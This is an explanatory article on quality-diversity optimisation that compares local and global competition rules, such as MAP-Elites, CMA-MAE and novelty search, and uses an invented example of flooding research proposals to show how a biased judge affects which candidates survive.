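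For the five flooding proposals, let D be the smallest distance between any two members of the set. With μ = 3 and a minimum mark of 4, the best set is simulation A, historical records and interviews, whose members are all at least 0.9 apart. The laboratory model has a mark of 6 but is left out in favour of proposals marked 5 and 4, because it is too close to others. Raising the minimum to 5.5 excludes historical records and interviews, the most unusual proposals. Only the two simulations and the laboratory model pass, so they form the set even though the simulations are just 0.1 apart.

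*Computing Diverse Sets of Solutions for Monotone Submodular Optimisation Problems* (2020) uses entropy as the measure of diversity. This suits problems in which each solution is a selection from a list of elements, such as the places where a city might put sensors:

H(P) = −[p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ]

where pᵢ is the fraction of solutions in the set that include element i. An element that appears in all the solutions or in none adds nothing. In a set of four, an element adds 0.5 if one or two solutions include it, but only about 0.31 if three do. The contribution is greatest at a fraction of 1/e, or roughly 37%, so the measure favours sets in which no element is in most of the solutions.

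The search is often very simple. *Coevolutionary Pareto Diversity Optimization* (2022) describes a version that makes one new solution at a time and discards it if it is infeasible or scores below f_min. Otherwise, the solution joins the set, which is now one too large, and the search removes the member that contributes least to diversity. That member could easily be the highest scorer, so the paper's algorithm is elitist, meaning that it protects the best solution from removal. Without this protection, its best result would be less competitive in quality.

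Since this procedure accepts only solutions that pass, it needs a starting set that already passes. In the 2022 paper, a different algorithm supplies one. This avoids the difficulty that minimal criteria novelty search has at the start, as long as somebody already knows how to find good solutions, which is often the case for problems in this field. *On the Use of Survival Selection Methods for Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation* (2026) lists applications such as the travelling salesperson problem (finding a short tour through a set of cities) and the minimum spanning tree problem (connecting a set of points with the smallest total edge weight). The 2026 paper also says that the field maximises structural diversity, or diversity in what solutions are made of. For example, two tours might count as different because they use different roads. Quality diversity more often concerns how solutions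 behave.

The user still has to choose f_min. *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Diversity Optimization* (2024) instead treats quality and diversity as equal goals. Its method uses existing multi-objective algorithms to evolve whole sets of solutions, each set with its own fitness.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to earn reward, has a close counterpart. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train a set of policies, which are rules for deciding what to do in each situation. The name stands for "Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality", and the problem has the same form as before:

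maximise Diversity(Π) subject to v(π) ≥ α · v* for every policy π in Π

Here v(π) is the average reward that a policy earns, v* is the most that any policy can earn on average, and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, a policy may give up as much as a tenth of the maximum reward to behave differently from the others. The threshold is relative to the maximum, so it adapts to the scale of the task's rewards. It also excludes any behavior that can earn at most 85% of the maximum, even the best example of that behavior.

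### A threshold in an ecological model

A threshold can determine how much variety a population maintains even if every kind is equally good. Kessler and Shnerb (2026), in *Diversification under Global Competition*, show this with a mathematical model of evolution. Organisms differ in a single trait x, and φ(x, t) is the density of organisms with that trait at time t. The density changes as follows:

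∂φ/∂t = D · ∂²φ/∂x² + φ · [φ > ε] − φ² − κMφ

The first term represents mutation, which spreads offspring to neighbouring trait values. The second represents reproduction. The bracket equals 1 if the density is above the threshold ε and 0 otherwise, so organisms with a given trait reproduce only if their density is above ε. The term φ² represents local competition between organisms with the same trait. In the last term, M is the total population and κ is the strength of competition for a resource that all organisms need, such as water.

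"Global competition" here means that each organism suffers from the total number of others, however different they are. Unlike global competition in quality diversity, it involves no comparison of scores.

The shared resource does not by itself limit how many kinds can exist. If ε is zero, the total population approaches a ceiling of 1/κ, while the range of traits keeps widening forever and the density at each trait value falls. The resource puts the same proportional burden on every trait value, so it limits the total without favouring the middle of the range over the edges.

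Any threshold above zero makes it possible for the spread to stop. At the edges of the range, the density is too low for reproduction, while deaths continue. If the population expands, M rises and the edges retreat. If it contracts, competition eases and they advance again. For small thresholds, the population settles into a broad plateau with the following height and width:

H ≈ (3ε²)^(1/3)

W ≈ 1 / (κ · (3ε²)^(1/3))

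With κ = 0.04, which Kessler and Shnerb use in many of their calculations, a threshold of 0.001 gives a width of about 1,730 in the model's units. Raising the threshold eightfold, to 0.008, reduces the width by three quarters, to about 430.

Kessler and Shnerb also simulated separate individuals with no explicit threshold. The range still stopped growing eventually, because indivisible individuals cannot be spread infinitely thin and small groups die out by chance, but it ended up considerably wider than in the equations. The simulation produced scattered clusters that kept appearing, moving and vanishing, rather than a plateau. The number of occupied trait values still grew with population size at about the rate that the equations predict for the width.

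The threshold in this model is on abundance, not quality. All trait values are equally good, and an organism at the edge fails only because there are too few like it. The model therefore provides no evidence about minimum scores. Its closest parallel in a search algorithm is a population in which a kind with one or two members tends to disappear before it reproduces. MAP-Elites has no such threshold, because the single elite in a cell is as likely to become a parent as any other elite. The result also depends on the model having only one trait. With many traits, nearly every mutation would create a new type, and Kessler and Shnerb say that their formulas may not hold in that case.

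### What raw score beside novelty overlooks

A raw score is still a global measure when it is paired with novelty. These are the two objectives of the Multi-Objective Landscape Exploration algorithm (MOLE). Mouret and Clune, who worked on MOLE before they developed MAP-Elites, criticize it and explain what this combination overlooks.

A candidate in a crowded region with middling scores can be discarded even if it is the best found in that region. Suppose the flooding search has collected 20 records proposals, all marked 5 or lower, and now finds one marked 5.9. Its novelty is only 0.1 because so many others are like it. Simulation A has a mark of 8 and a novelty of 0.3, so it dominates the new proposal on both counts. The search is likely to discard the new proposal, although it is the best of its kind and therefore what the user of a quality-diversity algorithm wants. In MAP-Elites, it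 would replace the elite in its cell.

So novelty protects the first few members of a kind, but not later improvements. A fixed minimum also fails to reward improvement above the threshold. At a threshold of 5.5, the new proposal and any later one marked 7 would both pass, and the search would not favor the 7.

Mouret and Clune add that MOLE is prone to the same cycling between regions as novelty search.

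They offer little evidence that this matters in practice. They report "anecdotally" that MAP-Elites did much better than MOLE on a pattern-recognition task for neural networks. The published MOLE maps combined the best results of 30 runs because many single runs had missed large regions. A single run of MAP-Elites gave a similar picture, but the MOLE runs used a coarser grid, and the draft contains no direct comparison. The argument about the crowded region follows from the definition of dominance, so it doesn't depend on these runs.

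### One threshold for each cell

A search can also keep a separate threshold for each niche and raise each one at its own pace. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023) do this with CMA-MAE, the algorithm in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*. They relate it to minimal criteria methods, but note that it uses a threshold per niche instead of a single global one, and that its thresholds rise during the search.

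The algorithm builds on CMA-ES, a widely used method for finding a single best solution. CMA-ES keeps a current search point, generates a batch of random variations around it, ranks them by score, and moves the point towards the highest-ranked. It also learns which directions of change tend to help. CMA-MAE works in the same way but ranks the batch differently and stores results in a grid:

1. Every cell starts with the same acceptance threshold t, which the user sets to the lowest acceptable score.
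2. The search generates a batch of candidates around the current point. For each one it finds the score f, the matching cell, and the improvement f − t.
3. If f is higher than t, the candidate replaces whatever is in the cell, and the threshold becomes (1 − a)t + a·f.
4. The search ranks the batch by improvement and moves towards the candidates with the most.

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the archive learning rate. It determines how far the threshold moves towards each score that the cell accepts. Suppose four records proposals arrive one after another in an empty cell, with marks of 6, 5, 6 and 4, and the threshold starts at 0:

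| Mark | a = 0: improvement | a = 0: new threshold | a = 0.5: improvement | a = 0.5: new threshold | a = 1: improvement | a = 1: new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −1 (rejected) | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 (rejected) | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 (rejected) | 5 | −2 (rejected) | 6 |

If a is 0, the threshold never moves and every cell keeps the same minimum, so the quality threshold is global. The improvement is then the score minus a constant, so ranking by improvement gives the same order as ranking by score. A simulation marked 8 always comes before a records proposal marked 5, however many simulations the archive has already received. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that CMA-MAE is equivalent to CMA-ES in this case, provided that CMA-ES takes its restarting points from the archive.

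If a is 1, the threshold rises to the score of each accepted candidate. A newcomer then has to beat the highest score the cell has ever held, as in MAP-Elites, and its improvement is the difference between its score and the threshold. Fontaine and Nikolaidis show that if the starting threshold is an extremely large negative number, this case matches an earlier algorithm, CMA-ME, apart from some details of selection and restarting. The low starting threshold gives candidates that open new cells an enormous improvement, so they rank above every candidate that improves an old cell, as they do in CMA-ME.

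With a = 0.5, the second proposal enters the cell although it is worse than the first, and the third enters although it only equals the first. The threshold is a moving average, so it can be below the best score so far. The archive may therefore lose its best solutions, and a program that uses the method has to store them separately, as Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) explain in *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*.

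### How a rising threshold moves the search

Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to stop the search from leaving good regions too early. Suppose the current elite in a cell scores 0.3 and the search finds a candidate that scores 99. That is an improvement of 98.7, so the search moves towards the new candidate. The next candidate in the same cell scores 100, the best result yet, but under CMA-ME its improvement is only 1, so the search will probably leave this promising region. If five candidates in a row each score 100 in a cell that starts at 0, the improvements under CMA-ME are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. With a = 0.5 they are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the reward for staying in the region shrinks gradually.

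The same fading eventually lets weaker kinds rank first. Suppose a batch contains a simulation marked 8 and a records proposal marked 5, both in empty cells with a threshold of 0. The simulation ranks first, with an improvement of 8 against 5. With a = 0.5, the threshold rises to 4 in the simulation cell and 2.5 in the records cell. A second simulation marked 8 raises the simulation threshold to 6. If the next batch again has a simulation marked 8 and a records proposal marked 5, their improvements are 2 and 2.5, so the records proposal ranks first.

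Admission to the archive is local, since a cell's threshold depends only on that cell's own history. The search is not guided entirely locally, because improvements from all cells are ranked together, and kinds of solution that can reach high scores get larger improvements at first. Fontaine and Nikolaidis observed this effect in their runs, where CMA-MAE began with the high-scoring regions and spread out as their thresholds rose.

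Once thresholds are close to the best attainable scores, the search mostly heads for cells it has visited less. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove this for the case where every candidate has the same score, and conjecture that it also holds in the long run when scores vary. When scores are equal and a is strictly between 0 and 1, each visit to a cell raises its threshold a little, so a less-visited cell offers a larger improvement. Setting a to 0 or 1 works less well, because with a = 0 all candidates tie, and with a = 1 a cell gives no further guidance after the first visit.

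They also compared five values of a on four test problems. In the first three, the descriptor is a simplified two-dimensional summary of a long list of numbers, and new cells are hard to reach. In the fourth, a robot arm has to put its tip in as many places as possible with its joints bent evenly. The figures are QD-scores divided by the number of cells:

| a | Sphere | Rastrigin (many local optima) | Plateau (large flat region) | Robot arm |
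|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 19.5 | 65.9 |
| 0.001 | 62.7 | 47.9 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| 0.01 | 64.9 | 52.7 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| 0.1 | 60.4 | 48.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| 1 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 34.0 | 75.9 |

All three intermediate values of a did better than both extremes on every problem, and the choice among them mattered little. The five versions differ only in a, so comparing them isolates the effect of the threshold rule. Comparing them with MAP-Elites would not isolate it, because MAP-Elites also generates candidates differently.

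The version with a = 0 scores poorly partly because it searches for one best solution, while the QD-score rewards filling many cells. The gap between a = 1 and the intermediate values is more informative, since both are meant to fill the grid. That gap is large on the three problems where new cells are hard to reach, but only about three points on the robot arm, where even simple methods fill most of the grid.

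The best learning rate a depends on the size of the cells. If the user divides every cell into four, each new cell receives about a quarter of the candidates, so its threshold rises more slowly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis correct for this with the formula a₂ = 1 − (1 − a₁)^r, where r is the number of new cells per old one. For r = 4, a learning rate of 0.01 becomes about 0.039. With this correction, CMA-MAE performed about equally well on coarse and fine grids, while the other algorithms they tested got better or worse as the cells changed size.

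The user also sets the starting threshold, which is the same in every cell. A cell's threshold never falls, so a candidate that scores below the starting threshold cannot enter even an empty cell. If the starting threshold is 5.5 and no records proposal can score above 5, the records cell stays empty whatever the value of a.

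## What have comparisons of local and global competition found?

Researchers have compared several of these rules directly. In most of the comparisons, local competition produced a wider range of good candidates. Results differ on whether it also made the single best candidate worse.

### Virtual creatures under four sets of objectives

In their 2011 experiment with virtual creatures, where the score is distance travelled and the body determines the niche, Lehman and Stanley ran one evolutionary algorithm with four sets of objectives:

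- score alone
- novelty alone
- novelty plus the score itself, so that every creature competed with every other on distance (global competition)
- novelty plus the number of nearest neighbours that a creature outperformed (local competition)

Each version had 15 runs. The best score is the furthest any creature travelled during a run. To measure coverage, Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over descriptor space and added up the distances from the grid points to the nearest creature in the final population. A third measure, niche exploitation, is how good the final creatures are for their niches.

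| Objectives | Best score | Coverage | Niche exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Tied for second | Worst | Below local |
| Novelty alone | Worst | Tied for best | Below local |
| Novelty and global competition | Best | Third | Below local |
| Novelty and local competition | Tied for second | Tied for best | Best |

"Tied" here means that the difference was not statistically significant.

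Typical runs that selected for score alone ended with a single body plan. Typical runs with novelty and global competition did too, although the novelty objective produced a wider range of heights and weights within that plan. Novelty alone produced many different bodies, but none of them could move effectively. With local competition, a single population often contained worm-like crawlers, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers.

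Lehman and Stanley attribute the lower best score to the fixed population size, since every place taken by a tall hopper is one fewer for improving the fastest body. However, local competition did no worse than selection by score alone, and did worse only than the version that combined the raw score with novelty. Some pressure towards diversity therefore evidently helped the search find fast creatures, and making the competition local removed that gain.

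### What the exploitation result measures

The best scores differed by several orders of magnitude between niches, so a plain average would depend almost entirely on a few fast niches. Lehman and Stanley therefore divided the logarithm of the best score in each niche by the logarithm of the best score that any run of any version had reached there, then averaged these ratios over all niches.

Suppose there are only two niches, one for medium bodies and one for tall, light bodies:

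| | Medium | Tall and light | Sum of scores | Niche exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in any run | 1,000 | 10 | | |
| Run A | 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 | 0.65 |
| Run B | 300 | 8 | 308 | 0.86 |

Run A's total score is more than three times run B's, but run B has higher exploitation because it comes close to the limit in both niches. Exploitation therefore fits the aim of local competition, but the result doesn't show that local competition would also have won on an unadjusted measure such as the QD-score.

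The local and global versions also differ in two of their three objectives, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two differences. One is the contest on distance. The other is the objective for uncommon genomes, which all four versions included. Lehman and Stanley applied it among neighbours in the local version and across the whole population in the global version. A fifth version that localised only the contest on distance would have separated the effects.

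### A test that MAP-Elites won on every measure

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three other methods on a task for small neural networks. Each network receives a pattern on an eight-pixel "retina" and classifies it by whether both the left and right halves contain an object. Its score is the percentage of the 256 possible patterns it classifies correctly. The descriptor consists of the network's connection cost, which is higher for longer connections, and its modularity, or how far it divides into separate parts. The final grid had 512 × 512 cells, or 262,144.

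The other methods were an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected on score alone, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling. Each had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. For these three, Mouret and Clune recorded every network that the method evaluated and kept the best in each cell. This is more generous than counting only the final population, because it includes good networks that the method later lost.

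MAP-Elites did significantly better on all four measures: the best single score, coverage, average quality over all fillable cells, and precision (here, the average quality of the cells a run filled, relative to the best known network for each cell). Its better top score surprised Mouret and Clune, because the ordinary algorithm optimizes only for that score. They think the retina task is deceptive.

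The paper describes its data as preliminary, mentions a plan to redo every experiment, and cautions readers against drawing firm conclusions. The main text gives a budget of 10,000 evaluations, but the methods section lists 10,000 iterations with batches of 2,000, or about 20 million evaluations. The larger figure is more plausible because 10,000 networks could fill at most 4% of the grid.

Random sampling also covered more cells than novelty search with local competition, which is odd because that method rewards novelty. Mouret and Clune could not explain the result and wanted to try more parameter settings. The settings they used may not have suited the task, so the experiment is weak evidence that MAP-Elites is the better of the two local rules.

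### Does local competition cost peak quality?

The two papers mostly compare local competition with different alternatives, so their results on the best single score conflict less than they seem to. In the creature experiment, local competition reached a lower best score than novelty combined with raw score, a combination the retina experiment did not test. Both experiments included selection by score alone, which local competition tied in the creature experiment and MAP-Elites beat in the retina experiment.

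A second experiment by Mouret and Clune did include a version that selected for both score and diversity. It evolved simulated soft robots built from small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff material like bone. The score was the distance a robot covered in ten simulated seconds, and the descriptors were the percentage of bone and the percentage of the available space that the robot filled. MAP-Elites had the highest median best score, but its best scores did not differ significantly from those of selection by score alone or by score and diversity. It did much better on coverage and on average quality over all fillable cells.

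That result cannot rule out a moderate harm or benefit. Mouret and Clune started ten runs of each method, but only eight runs of MAP-Elites, seven of selection by score and five of the combination had finished when they posted the draft.

MAP-Elites was significantly worse on precision in the soft-robot test. It divided about 1.4 million evaluations among up to 16,384 cells, while the other two methods used theirs on very few cells. Mouret and Clune expect longer runs to close the gap, but did not test this.

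The tasks and budgets may explain the rest of the disagreement. If a search can find the best solution by steadily improving one kind of candidate, effort spent on other kinds delays it. On a deceptive task, that effort may help if the search runs long enough. The creature experiment used about 500,000 evaluations per run, compared with perhaps 20 million in the retina experiment. Neither paper varied deception alone or budget alone, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

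### A proof that weaker solutions can lead to better ones

MAP-Elites can keep hundreds of thousands of parents, so its success might come from its large memory rather than from local competition. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, compared it mathematically with a global rule that stores as many solutions as MAP-Elites has cells. The global rule is a simple evolutionary algorithm like the one in the TwoMax proof, where each new solution competes with the worst of μ stored ones. Both algorithms use the same mutation method and number of random starting solutions, but they differ in which stored solution a new one has to beat.

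One of their problems is to choose at most k items from a list of n. Adding an item never lowers the score, but each item adds less when the selection is already large. For example, when placing sensors, a new sensor is less useful where others already cover the area. The descriptor is the number of items chosen, so each cell holds the best selection of a given size.

Qian and colleagues prove that MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible score in O(n²(log n + k)) evaluations on average. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction for this class of problems. For scores that only approximately have diminishing returns, they prove a fraction of 1 − e^(−γ), where γ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how close the score comes to having diminishing returns.

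The proof for exact diminishing returns has two stages:

1. MAP-Elites finds the empty selection. It can always pick the smallest stored selection as a parent and remove one item. The result enters the archive because its cell is still empty. This stage takes an average of order n² log n evaluations.
2. It builds up from zero items to k. For any selection, there is an item that closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible score. The chance of picking the right parent and adding only that item is at least 1/(e·n·(n + 1)) in each round. After k such steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is less than 1/e.

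To show how the global rule can fail, Qian and colleagues use a network of two groups of points, with a line from every point in one group to every point in the other. Suppose the groups have 110 and 190 points, and the task is to choose at most 110 points that together touch as many lines as possible. Choosing the whole smaller group touches all 20,900 lines. Choosing 110 points from the larger group touches only 12,100, but this choice is hard to improve because swapping one point for a point in the smaller group lowers the score to 12,071, and the score doesn't exceed 12,100 until more than 30 points have been swapped.

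If the global algorithm fills up with selections from the larger group, one mutation has to make all those swaps at once. MAP-Elites can start again from a small selection. One point from the smaller group touches 190 lines, which would put it at the bottom of a global ranking, but MAP-Elites keeps it as the best selection of size one. Adding more points from the same group raises the score to 380, then 570, and eventually 20,900. By the bounds in the proof, this takes at most about 28.5 million evaluations on average.

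The other problem is set cover, where the task is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all m elements. The descriptor is the number of elements covered. MAP-Elites finds a collection whose total weight is at most ln m + 1 times the minimum. This takes on the order of m·n·(m + log n + log(w_max/w_min)) evaluations on average, where n is the number of sets and w_max and w_min are the highest and lowest weights of a set.

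The trap in this case is a single set that covers every element. With 50 sets, it has a cost of 2^50, while the other 49 each have a cost of 1 and cover one element. A collection of 48 of these smaller sets is one step from the best answer, but it misses an element, so the global ranking puts it below the set that covers everything. MAP-Elites keeps the collection because it covers 48 elements at the lowest cost.

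For both examples, Qian and colleagues prove that the global algorithm's average running time grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem. The average is misleading, though, because the proofs rely on extremely unlucky runs. In such a run of the set-cover example, one starting solution contains only the expensive set, and the algorithm copies it until no other solutions remain. With 50 sets, the chance of this is less than one in 10^50. Escaping then takes about 10^85 evaluations, which makes the average enormous even if nearly every run finishes quickly.

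The bound for the network example is weaker still. With groups in the same proportions as above, the lower bound on the average is less than one evaluation until the number of points passes about 200 million. The true average could be much higher, since the proof includes only one way of getting trapped, but the bound is too weak to show much about typical runs of ordinary size.

The descriptors also suit these problems unusually well. Both count progress towards a complete solution, so moving from cell to cell follows the same path as a greedy algorithm that adds the most useful item at each step. Qian and colleagues note that the known running times for MAP-Elites match those for GSEMO, a multi-objective algorithm that treats the descriptor as another objective and compares solutions across different descriptor values. The benefit on these problems therefore comes from keeping small or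 incomplete solutions, which is also possible without strictly local contests.

Evidence from actual searches fits this account. In the retina experiment, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four elites and found that each lineage had passed through many regions of the grid. Most elites had a parent in the same part of descriptor space, but often not in a neighbouring cell.

### Comparisons between local rules

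Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared local rules with one another to see which gives the better archive. They tested Dominated Novelty Search against MAP-Elites, against an archive that enforces a minimum distance between members, and against Cluster-Elites, which moves its cells to fit the candidates found so far. They ran each experiment ten times.

On three tasks with simulated walking robots, Dominated Novelty Search had significantly higher QD-scores and coverage than the minimum-distance archive and Cluster-Elites. It also beat MAP-Elites on two of the tasks, both of which have grid cells that are impossible to reach. One used a two-legged walker whose descriptor was how often each foot touched the ground, and the other used a four-legged robot among obstacles. Without the obstacles, the grid fitted the space well, and Dominated Novelty Search and MAP-Elites were about equal.

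In the maze tasks, where the descriptor is a series of positions along the robot's path, Dominated Novelty Search beat MAP-Elites at every number of positions tested. Its lead over the other two methods was not significant with 2 or 10 positions. It also did best when the system learned the descriptor during the search, a case where a fixed grid cannot work.

The scoring method may have affected the size of these leads. To treat all methods alike, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues transferred each final population to a new grid with randomly placed cells. Two elites from different MAP-Elites cells can land in the same new cell, where only the better one counts. The researchers also included a version of MAP-Elites that used the same grid for search and scoring, as an upper limit for what a grid could achieve.

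The tests show that the choice of local rule can matter a lot, especially when the grid fits the task badly. Because Dominated Novelty Search ranks the whole pool, its success also suggests that an archive can be diverse without isolating the niches from each other. None of the methods used global competition, and the tests did not compare best single scores.

### Learning the rule of competition

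*Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (Faldor, Lange and Cully, 2025) replaces the fixed competition formula in Dominated Novelty Search with a learned rule. A small neural network receives the scores and descriptors of the whole population and gives each candidate a competition fitness. An outer evolutionary search adjusts the network by running many complete inner searches with it and measuring how well they do.

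The inner searches used 22 standard mathematical test functions, with random rotations and added noise. The descriptors were random low-dimensional summaries of the solutions. Faldor and colleagues trained one version of the network for the best score, one for novelty and one for a combination of the two. The network had no built-in preference for local competition and did not have to keep the best candidate.

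The version trained only for the best score still kept a varied population. On the training functions, it reached higher scores than a genetic algorithm with global competition, and its populations were more novel. In a task with a simulated two-legged robot, it kept about 40% as much diversity as MAP-Elites, while the genetic algorithm kept less than 10%. Its training did not reward diversity, so it probably kept a varied population because diversity helped it reach high scores.

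The evidence is less clear for tasks outside the training set. Over 32 runs on each of several robot tasks, the learned rule scored significantly higher overall than MAP-Elites, Dominated Novelty Search and novelty search, but its lead over the genetic algorithm was not significant. The genetic algorithm, which uses global competition, therefore remained competitive on best score, even though its populations had become much more alike.

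Faldor and colleagues also replaced the robots' descriptors with random numbers. The learned rule then performed about as well as the genetic algorithm, but it did better with the real descriptors. This indicates that the rule used the descriptors to decide which weaker candidates were worth keeping. A designer who wants local competition to improve the best score therefore needs a descriptor that reflects useful differences between candidates.

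The version trained on both score and novelty performed almost as well as Dominated Novelty Search. Like Dominated Novelty Search, the learned rules can take the whole population into account, so their results do not support strict separation between niches.

### No direct test of a quality threshold

None of these experiments compares applying one minimum score to every niche with keeping the best candidate in each. The global algorithm in the theorem keeps the top μ solutions and has no fixed minimum score. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call one of their methods "Threshold-Elites", but its threshold is a distance in descriptor space.

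Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that CMA-MAE had a higher QD-score at a learning rate of 1 than at 0 on all four problems. But the learning rate also changes where the algorithm searches for new candidates, so the difference does not come from admission to the archive alone.

A controlled test would change only the admission rule and try several minimum scores, since the minimum determines which niches can be filled. In the creature experiment, the best scores differed by orders of magnitude between niches, so even a minimum that was modest for the fastest bodies would have excluded some of the slowest ones entirely.

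## When does an unusual research proposal survive a strict shared judge?

Until someone runs an experiment that changes only the admission rule, a small calculation can at least show what each rule does with the same marks. The six flooding proposals below and their marks are invented. Each proposal has a position on a new scale from 0 to 10, which measures how far its method is from standard computer simulation. Proposals A, B and C use simulations, D uses a laboratory model, and E and F use old letters and diaries to reconstruct past floods. One judge marks all six out of ten.

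| Proposal | Position | Mark | Novelty (mean distance to 2 nearest) | Of those 2, how many it outscores | Competition fitness in Dominated Novelty Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 8.5 | (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 | 2 | no higher mark: +∞ |
| B | 1.2 | 8.0 | (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25 | 1 | only A is higher: 0.20 |
| C | 1.5 | 7.6 | (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.40 | 0 | (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.40 |
| D | 4.0 | 7.2 | (2.5 + 2.8)/2 = 2.65 | 0 | (2.5 + 2.8)/2 = 2.65 |
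| E | 8.0 | 5.4 | (0.3 + 4.0)/2 = 2.15 | 1 | (4.0 + 6.5)/2 = 5.25 |
| F | 8.3 | 4.9 | (0.3 + 4.3)/2 = 2.30 | 0 | (0.3 + 4.3)/2 = 2.30 |

For simplicity, suppose that the rules based on Pareto dominance keep only the non-dominated front, although real algorithms also keep some dominated candidates when they have room. The MAP-Elites grid has cells of width 2, starting at 0, and a proposal on a border belongs to the cell above it.

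| Rule | Keeps | What happens to E |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum of 7 | A, B, C, D | It misses the minimum by 1.6 |
| Top four marks | A, B, C, D | It comes fifth |
| Novelty and raw mark | A, C, D | D has a higher mark and is more novel |
| MAP-Elites | A, D, E | It beats F, the only other proposal in its cell |
| Novelty search with local competition | A, D, E | Only A outscores more neighbours, and A is less novel |
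| Dominated Novelty Search, 3 places | A, E, D | It is far from everything with a higher mark |

The three global rules reject E and the three local ones keep it. The rule based on novelty and raw mark rejects E only narrowly, and only because of F, a slightly worse version of the same idea. Without F, the two proposals nearest to E would be D and C. E's novelty would then be 5.25, the highest of all, so nothing could dominate it and it would stay on the front.

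### A judge who marks one niche down

E's mark of 5.4 could mean that E is a mediocre proposal. It could also mean that E is a good proposal of a kind the judge dislikes. A simple model separates these possibilities by splitting the mark into three parts:

s = q − p + e

Here s is the mark, q is the proposal's true quality, p is a penalty that is the same for every proposal in a niche, and e is noise that averages zero. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that human reviewers of conference papers stressed novelty and clarity, while the language model GPT-5-mini stressed rigour and implementation. The size of any penalty therefore probably depends on who is judging.

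When two proposals from the same niche compete, the search looks only at the difference between their marks:

s(E) − s(F) = [q(E) − p + e(E)] − [q(F) − p + e(F)] = [q(E) − q(F)] + [e(E) − e(F)]

The judge's penalty on letters and diaries, however harsh, lowers both proposals' scores equally, so the better one wins the cell unless noise reverses their order.

Against a fixed minimum T, nothing cancels:

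s ≥ T is the same condition as q + e ≥ T + p

Ignoring noise, with a minimum of 7 and a penalty of 2, a proposal from E's niche needs a true quality of at least 9 to pass. Even A, the best proposal in the pool, would fail if it came from that niche.

A ranking of proposals from different niches goes wrong when the judge is stricter with some niches than with others. Being equally strict with every proposal is a problem only for rules with a fixed minimum score. If the judge took two more points off every proposal, the top four would stay the same, but all six would fail the fixed minimum.

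MAP-Elites uses only the order of the marks within a cell, so the penalty doesn't have to be a subtraction, as long as it preserves that order. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a hiring committee that divides its estimate of every applicant from one group by the same number, which is greater than 1. This preserves the order within the group but shrinks the gaps, so noise of a given size reverses more comparisons. If a judge gave every proposal in a cell the lowest possible mark, the marks could no longer be used to rank them.

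### Noise and penalty do different damage

Suppose the marks in the table are averages, and each single mark is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of half a point. E is better than F by half a point, but if the judge reads each proposal once, F beats E about 24% of the time. If the judge reads each proposal four times and the search uses the mean, F wins only about 8% of the time.

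Against the fixed minimum, rereading does not help E. If its true quality is 7.4 and there is no penalty, one reading passes it about 79% of the time. With a penalty of 2, that falls to less than one time in 1,000, and averaging several readings makes the rejection more certain still. More careful marking reduces noise but leaves the penalty where it was. (Noise also inflates the marks of winners, and the *Extract-QD Framework* (2025), which covers search with uncertain scores, lets a cell hold several candidates instead of one.)

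A judge may also mark unusual proposals less consistently than familiar ones, without marking them lower on average. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models this case with two groups that have the same bell curve of true quality and receive unbiased marks, but with more noise in one group's marks. If a single ranking selects fewer than half of the candidates, it takes a larger share of the group with noisier marks.

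For example, suppose true quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the judge's marks has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar proposals and 1 for unusual ones. About 3.7% of familiar proposals then reach a mark of 7, compared with 7.9% of unusual ones. The unusual proposals benefit from luck, since a mark of 7 corresponds to an expected true quality of 6.6 for a familiar proposal but only 6.0 for an unusual one. A judge's unfamiliarity with unusual proposals can therefore help them as well as harm them.

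Emelianov and colleagues prove that, in this model, selecting the same fraction of each group always yields higher average true quality among those selected than a ranking that ignores groups. This is a form of local competition, since candidates compete only within their own group. The proof depends on the groups being equally good. Someone who knew how noisy each group's marks were could do better by correcting for that noise directly.

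### Taking the penalty away

Now suppose E and F carry a two-point penalty and the other proposals carry none. Without the penalty, E would score 7.4 and F 6.9.

E now passes the minimum of 7, while F misses it by 0.1. E also joins the front on novelty and raw mark, because D is still more novel but no longer has the higher mark. E takes fourth place and pushes D out of the top four. MAP-Elites keeps A, D and E, as before.

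The two rules that use neighbours are only partly protected from the judge's penalty. In novelty search with local competition, E's two nearest neighbours are F and D. The penalty doesn't affect the comparison with F, but D comes from another niche, four units away. E outscores only F with the penalty but outscores both without it, so removing the penalty raises E's local competition score from 1 to 2. E then matches A on that measure and is far more novel, so it dominates A. As a result, A, the best proposal in the pool, drops off the front, leaving only D and E.

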